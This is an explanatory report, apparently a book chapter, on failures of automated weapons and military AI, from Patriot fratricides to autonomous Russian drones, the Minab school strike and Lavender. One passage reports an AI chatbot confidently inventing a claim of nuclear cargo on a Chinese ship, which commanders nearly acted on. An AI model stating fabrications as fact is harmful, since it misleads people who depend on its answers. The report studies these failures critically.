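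### The missile that did not exist

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). Shortly after midnight on 2 April, he and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

A Patriot battery reported White's jet as an Iraqi missile, and a battalion command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, according to the official summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The second battery fired two interceptors, and White died.

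Two batteries reporting the same missile would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If each has a one in 100 chance of producing a false missile track at a given moment, the chance that both do so independently is one in 10,000. But if something affects both radars at once, the chance of two false tracks may still be close to one in 100, and the second report then adds almost no evidence.

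The radars may well have shared a cause of error. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's signals, and that the system had then matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. If he is right, having more batteries in the area helped cause the mistake and also made it look better confirmed.

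Accounts differ on who decided to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, some units had started keeping their launchers on standby, which left the system in automatic mode but unable to fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley says that the officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher would fire at once. On this account, he thought a human still had to approve the shot, when humans could only intervene to stop it.

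According to The Washington Post, however, the official summary said the command centre had ordered the launch. In a third version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an operator approved the Patriot's recommendation to fire without examining the information himself. Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11, that the battalion's electronic data recorders were not working. It may therefore be impossible to establish which version is correct.

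It is also unclear why the interceptors hit a jet if they were fired at a missile that did not exist. They were PAC-3s, a newer type that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own radar for the final approach. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18 because it happened to be there. Postol thought this pointed to a separate fault, since an interceptor should search only a limited area and not change course sharply to reach something else. Raytheon emphasised problems beyond the Patriot, such as poor identification of friendly aircraft.

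Riggs had spent time with the same battalion before and during the invasion, and his report suggests that the false tracks should not have surprised the Army. In Kuwait he watched soldiers react to what looked like an incoming missile until a Raytheon employee ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had similar trouble before the war, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

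Riggs relies on unnamed sources for some of his account, including what happened to White's companion. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they checked the flight data first and held their fire. Speed alone could have helped them tell the two apart, because a jet flies much more slowly than a ballistic missile. The next day, the screens of the battery that had killed White showed 15 supposed missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

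If these accounts are right, the same kind of machine made the same kind of error several times, and the outcome depended on the crews. The southern battery had an advantage, though, because it was farther from the supposed missile and had time to look. The crew near Karbala thought a missile was seconds from hitting them.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached Hawley, who was not surprised by the Patriot's failures in Iraq. He had warned about automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

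Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to decisions the Army and its contractors made long before the war. Designers had automated every function they could and left the rest to operators, without finding out whether people could do it reliably. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes mistook one kind of object for another, but neither the software updates nor the training fully dealt with the problem. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested this, and many users still believed that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

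Training made the problem worse. Crews practised set routines and passed if they carried them out correctly, so they learned little about questioning a doubtful track. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and moved them on before they had mastered the job. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but added that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

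Hawley calls the crews' behaviour automation bias, a kind of overreliance that experiments on operators have since measured more carefully. The crews did what the Army had taught them to do, so his explanation does not imply that they were lazy or foolish. The system was also right most of the time, so checking it would usually have seemed like a waste of seconds.

Hawley considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew equivalent to a fully automated weapon. He thinks officials often treat the requirement for human control as met if somebody is sitting at the console. He also doubts that better training could solve the whole problem, because people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

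An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to be made ready, because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight. In December 2004, Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What changed, and what it cost

The most drastic response came during the war, after White's death, when the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The restriction led to no deaths only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Another missile could have got through, as at Dhahran, this time because the rules were too cautious.

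Later changes were less extreme. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which engineers added so that operators must explicitly agree to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as keeping launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Army doctrine now also requires manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews can choose either mode but typically use automatic. This rule alone would not have saved the Tornado, because if the software classified it the same way, it would still be treated as one of these missiles.

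The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control and better information to act on. Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less data than people assumed, and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

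Training improved more slowly than the equipment. Instructors began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but the courses did not get much longer. In a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team again saw crews shoot down simulated friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

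He would keep automation, because a crew that insists on checking every target could be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together. In that case, trusting the machine too little would be more dangerous than trusting it too much. He advises building trust gradually, as crews learn from experience when the system works and when it does not.

### Two accidents with guns

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles at close range. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The destroyer's Phalanx tracked the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within range. The gun was designed to fire at moving objects in front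 of it and could not distinguish the aircraft from the target it was towing.

In October 2007, a computer-controlled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground, and fired along a line of soldiers, killing nine. A military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a broken pin. Early reports had suggested that the software might be at fault, and writers on killer robots still cite the case as an example of a machine out of control. If the inquiry was right, the gun did not select the soldiers as targets, and the accident is evidence about faulty machinery and exercise safety rather than machine decisions.

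### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own jets with Aegis, the same system that the Vincennes had carried 36 years earlier. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December, the cruiser misidentified an F/A-18 coming in to land on the carrier as a Houthi cruise missile and fired at it. The jet's two crew members saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected just in time.

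About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile heading toward them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, as well as rapid mistakes that night. The ship's IFF had broken down several times during the deployment, and its tactical data link, which should have shown where friendly aircraft were, was also unreliable. A new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators did not know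 the IFF had failed, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, who were likely to respond. People called for the cruiser to stop firing, but its crew either did not hear the calls or ignored them.

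Part of the IFF problem came from software that other American warships also used. Navy officials said they had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Better operators on the cruiser would not have fixed those faults, but they might have noticed that the unknown contacts were flying towards a carrier that was expecting its aircraft back.

Investigators judged that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available to him, even though he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy replaced him just over a month after the shootdown. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado also lacked a working IFF reply and a good picture of the sky, but escaped blame because it had followed its rules. The Gettysburg's captain had more information and more people to help him interpret it. Investigators also found that he could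 have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his ship's equipment and crew before that night.

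## How have drones and robotic boats failed in use?

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, and it had no radio link to them. As it approached, its software apparently selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that it missed and crashed into a block of flats, where the explosion injured people who had taken shelter. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

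On the day of the strike, the regional governor announced that a drone had hit the petrol station, killing two people and injuring nine, according to Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. Seven weeks later, a New York Times investigation based largely on Ukrainian evidence concluded that the drone had picked its own target.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

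Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the remains of the drone, a Molniya, along with other Molniyas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons for thinking that nobody was steering. The drones carried video cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells to students and start-ups from $249. Officials said that the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images that helped it stay on course and the code that showed what kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

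The missing antenna proves little by itself. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could be following a preset route. The computer could have been only for navigation. The code is better evidence, because a drone flying to a fixed point doesn't need software that recognises propane tanks, but it shows only what the drone was able to do.

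The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The public depends on officials and experts from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, for information about what the code contains.

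Their account fits earlier warnings, so Ukraine did not invent the explanation after the strike. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in the region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board. He had previously seen this arrangement only in the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

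According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said that if the findings were correct, the attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. She had earlier denied that "killer robots" were in use on the battlefield in Ukraine, in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Her claim about the attack is narrower than some of the headlines. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which cannot be right if landmines count.

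### The operators' intention and the drone's mistake

The people who launched the drone meant to attack a petrol station. Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) reports that several others, in the Zaporizhzhia, Mykolaiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, had come under attack in late June. A week after the strike, the Russian military analyst Alexei Leonkov described burning petrol stations up to 100 kilometres behind the front as a way to starve the Ukrainian army of fuel, in Украина.ру's *Следом прилетает ракета* (2026). He was talking to a state-owned news site and had good reason to make the campaign sound effective. He presented the choice of petrol stations as deliberate, though he also described a different method, in which reconnaissance drones find the targets and AI helps to pass them to attack drones.

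A petrol station that serves the public is normally a civilian object. It can become a military target if it supplies troops, but an attack on it must still be proportionate. No published account suggests that the drone's software could assess this, or even that it tried to detect people. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up the propane tanks and might have killed more people than it did by missing.

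The machine's own mistake was failing to get round a building near the station, which is an error of navigation rather than target recognition. The reports do not explain whether the software missed the wall, detected it too late or attempted a turn that the aircraft could not make. The software apparently did not change after launch. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej notes that the case did not involve AI that adapts to battlefield conditions. The Russians could therefore have tested the same software against obstacles before sending it over a city. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks they are using the attacks to find and correct the software's errors.

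Pilots watching through a drone's camera might avoid a crash, but they protect civilians only if they want to. Human Rights Watch (2025) documented at least 45 deliberate Russian drone attacks on civilians and civilian objects in Kherson city between June and December 2024. The drones were quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, and their pilots could see what they were attacking.

People in Zaporizhzhia have hung nets over hundreds of kilometres of road to protect against drones. They have also begun putting plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for the drones' software to recognise. This may save the tanks, but a drone that cannot find one may either crash harmlessly or attack something else, depending on its code.

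### Choosing a target and choosing a kind of target

With most drones that use AI in this war, a person picks the target and software only finishes the attack. This is *terminal guidance*, which soldiers also call last-mile autonomy.

Suppose a pilot sees a military truck through the drone's camera from 500 metres away and marks it on the screen. The software then follows the truck from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. At 25 metres per second, the drone takes 20 seconds to get there, and it keeps going if jamming cuts the link. If smoke hides the truck, the software can lock on to the car beside it. A bus could also pull up alongside the truck when the pilot can no longer call off the attack. But a person still looked at this particular truck and decided to destroy it.

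If a drone chooses its own target within a category, its operators give it only an area and a type of object, such as trucks, and nobody has to see the particular truck before the attack. Better image recognition would not prevent all of its mistakes, because the drone may correctly identify a truck but attack it while it is parked outside a school.

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In September, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module from $150 and claims that it multiplies hit rates by two to five.

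As with the Altius, an army could switch from one arrangement to the other without buying new aircraft, because only the software has to change.

The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to fall between the two. Its operators picked the petrol station, and its software picked an object there. The ICRC would still call it autonomous, because the operators did not know exactly what it would hit. But an officer who aims a cruise missile at the middle of a petrol station may not know which pump it will hit either. "Fully autonomous" overstates the drone's autonomy if its software could search only the station, but fits much better if the drone could have flown on to look for tanks elsewhere in the city. The published evidence does not show which is true.

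### The "Terminator" test and the Kargu-2

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, a British magazine, about a much clearer case of machines choosing whom to kill. He said Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode and attacked everything their software recognised in a set area. The operators received no video and could not intervene, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the testers concluded that the quadcopters had killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

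If this happened as he described it, the loss of contact was planned and the drones worked as intended, so it would be an example of autonomy rather than a control failure.

Kokhanovskyy's account is weak evidence even for that. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. There is also no video of the attacks. Bodies found later on a heavily contested battlefield could have been there already, or artillery could have killed the men. The account also doesn't show that the drones could tell one person from another. They were set to attack whatever they found, so a wounded soldier trying to surrender would have been in as much danger as one who was firing.

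Ukraine bans fully autonomous attacks on people in the final stage of a drone's flight, according to Tom's Hardware, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. An officer from a Ukrainian drone regiment that took no part in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. Ukraine has since tested drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said these tests targeted fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

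The older claim about the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, rests on a few sentences in a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that in 2020, as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli, drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted them down. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

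The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the troops. The remark about data links describes how the weapons were set up, not whether one of them found its own target in a particular attack. The manufacturer says an operator selects the target. According to Главком, nobody has confirmed that a Kargu-2 killed anyone in the incident. The Libyan case therefore shows little more than that a drone advertised as capable of autonomous attack was probably on the battlefield.

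### Collisions off California

The US Navy wants fleets of uncrewed boats that can move in swarms without a person directing each one. Most of the sea drones that Ukraine has used successfully against Russia's Black Sea Fleet are remote-controlled, so the software on the American boats would have to do much more.

During a test off the California coast in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The two vessels came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Reuters investigation, carried by TRT World, also describes an accident a few weeks earlier. A crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water without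 serious injury.

A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the externally supplied software that was supposed to control them. Faults like this are hard to find by testing each product alone, because each can work well until the two are connected. The collision also shows that stopping is not always safe, because a boat that shuts down when it loses its instructions becomes an obstacle if the boats around it keep moving.

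Afterwards, the Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so the explanation of the causes comes from one anonymous source.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril had failed in a Navy exercise off California that May. According to the newspaper, a test of the company's Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius drone in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology.

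The reply is reasonable for the tests, because engineers learn little from tests that never fail. It is less convincing for the Altius, which soldiers were relying on in combat. None of the reported Anduril failures involved a machine choosing the wrong person to attack, so they are mainly evidence about reliability.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Drones that fly without a link are harder to investigate than the air-defence accidents, which left surviving crews and, in some cases, good recordings. These drones send back no video and destroy themselves if they work, so investigators learn most from the ones that fail to explode. The code from Zaporizhzhia was readable only because nobody had encrypted it, and Russia could easily start encrypting such code. The talks in Geneva this November could produce an agreement that allows terminal guidance but bans drones that choose their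 own targets. Such an agreement would depend on the same kind of evidence.

Many of the people who describe these events have something to gain. Ukrainian officials want other countries to stop electronic parts from reaching Russia, a drone maker benefits if his product sounds formidable, and contractors want to keep their contracts. Their claims may still be true, but outsiders rarely check them. Some well-known stories describe events that never happened, including the 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator.

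Even attacks by piloted drones are hard to count. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calls its list of Russian drone strikes on civilians an illustrative sample, because many strikes go unreported or lack enough confirmation. No comparable list exists for autonomous drones. About six drones flew into Zaporizhzhia together on 6 July, and the published accounts explain what happened to only one of them.

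Armed forces rarely publish how many attempts they make or how many fail, so outsiders can rarely calculate a failure rate. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but that increase alone doesn't show whether the success rate changed. For example, if successful strikes rose from 100 to 1,000 while launches rose from 200 to 2,000, the success rate stayed at 50 percent. If launches rose from 200 to 4,000 instead, it fell to 25 percent.

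## How have targeting and intelligence systems misled commanders?

An officer using a decision-support system usually sees a summary, not the evidence behind it. If the summary is wrong, even a careful officer can approve a bad attack. Software played different roles in a strike on an Iranian school, a plan to board a Chinese ship and Israel's bombing of suspected militants in Gaza. Most public information about its role comes from unnamed officials and officers.

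### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

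The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

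*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account of the strike and relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

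That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

Officials reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the record. They reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake, because the walls and the football pitch were already there. To catch it, somebody would have had to compare the image with an older one, or look at it without assuming it showed a base.

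### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, so planners had only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes for each target. Many people shared the work, but they also had to choose weapons, plan routes and coordinate the strikes.

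The school then passed through the usual reviews by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, and a weapons specialist can correctly work out which missile would destroy it, without either of them finding out whether the building is a naval headquarters. If all the reviewers start from the same record, an error in it can mislead all of them.

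Two other checks might have tested the record itself. One is target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, used it.

The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut them by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

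### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that finds objects in drone video. The version Palantir now supplies combines more than 150 kinds of data.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then, but these figures have little to do with Minab. Maven's accuracy matters only if someone uses it to check the building, and Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The school was a fixed site with an entry in a database.

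At Minab, Maven mainly helped prepare the target list. Such lists had taken hours to prepare in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took minutes. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification as a naval base, and Maven included it among the recommended first-day targets. The recommendation would have been reasonable if the site had still been a naval base.

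The role of language models is less clear. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's model Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti reports that Claude has a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Neither account shows that Claude processed anything about the school.

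According to the officials, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. The officials did not know why staff expected this. These staff took the absence of a warning as evidence that a person or system had checked the intelligence, so they were misled without accepting a false statement from Maven.

Palantir has since built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Whether such a feature makes people safer depends partly on how human reviewers respond to it. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets have seriously outdated records, and reviewers working alone would catch half of them.

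| Who checks | Share of bad records caught | Bad records that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 5 |
| Good software, while people stop checking | 80% | 2 |
| Good software and people, making independent errors | 90% | 1 |
| Poor software, while people stop checking | 30% | 7 |
| Software that does not check, while people assume it does | 0% | 10 |

The last row is an extreme version of what the officials described. The second row shows that relying on software isn't always a mistake, since the software can be better than the people it replaces. Centcom's staff apparently relied on a check without knowing whether it existed.

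### Who was to blame?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were responsible. They said analysts had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to enter them in the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have exposed it.

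Months later, Bloomberg's sources with direct knowledge of the investigation also blamed old intelligence, but they blamed over-reliance on AI as well. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the accuracy of the data or for detecting bad intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People and their databases produced the false record, and Maven passed it on. Palantir's answer is about who had the duty to check, so it could be correct even if Centcom's staff believed otherwise. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. I put more weight on the later account because its sources had seen the inquiry and it includes the earlier explanation.

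American forces made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, before Maven existed. They bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav military supply agency. The databases that should have exposed the error still had the embassy at its old location, three years after it had moved. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but those doubts never reached the right people, and the strike went ahead.

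It is hard to say whether the school would have survived if Centcom had not used Maven. The site was probably on a target list that the command had compiled over decades. But staff working by hand might not have prepared 1,000 targets in time, and might have postponed some of the less important ones.

Nobody has shown that a machine ordered the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his own assessment, made without published findings to rely on.

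A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

### An inquiry without a published report

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon officially maintained that it was still under way. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to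 give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but this would not necessarily make it public. The report was still unpublished nine months after the war began, according to Wattan News Agency's summary of an article in The Atlantic.

The death toll also varies between sources. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a figure of 156 in April: 73 boys and 47 girls from the school, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

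### The cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

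This kind of error is called a *hallucination*. A language model builds its answer from patterns in text, and an invented statement can sound as confident as an accurate one. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the finding as an intelligence report. Commanders accepted the report, boarding teams got ready, and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

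According to UNN's *The US nearly started a war with China*, officials did not examine the report more closely until shortly before the planned interception. When they discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, they called off the operation, and the ship continued on its way.

The whole story rests on a CNN report of 18 September that cites four unnamed sources, and other outlets' retellings are not independent confirmation. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says Centcom did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but whether that led to war would have depended on how the crew and the two governments responded.

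CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The choice of chatbot matters because it drew on classified material. Either the military had given analysts an unreliable government system for sensitive work, or someone had put classified material into an unreliable public one.

The published accounts do not include the officials' reason for looking again. The check may have been routine, which would mean the military has a safeguard that works, although late. It may also have happened only because somebody found the claim odd, in which case the military was lucky.

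A false finding of this kind is dangerous even if the chatbot is usually right. Suppose analysts ask about 10,000 ships, one of which is carrying nuclear components. The chatbot always identifies that ship, but it also wrongly reports nuclear components on one in every 1,000 harmless ships. It will produce about ten false alarms and one true one, so only about one alarm in eleven will be correct, even though the chatbot is right about 99.9 percent of the harmless ships.

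The analyst could have caught the mistake by checking the manifest and the intercepts for the components. It became harder for anyone else to catch once the answer was in a standard report, because a chatbot's guess in that format looks like an analyst's finding. American intelligence standards call for analysts to describe the quality of their sources and how uncertain they are, because readers cannot judge a conclusion without this information. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

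### Lavender

The best-known allegations about AI targeting come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

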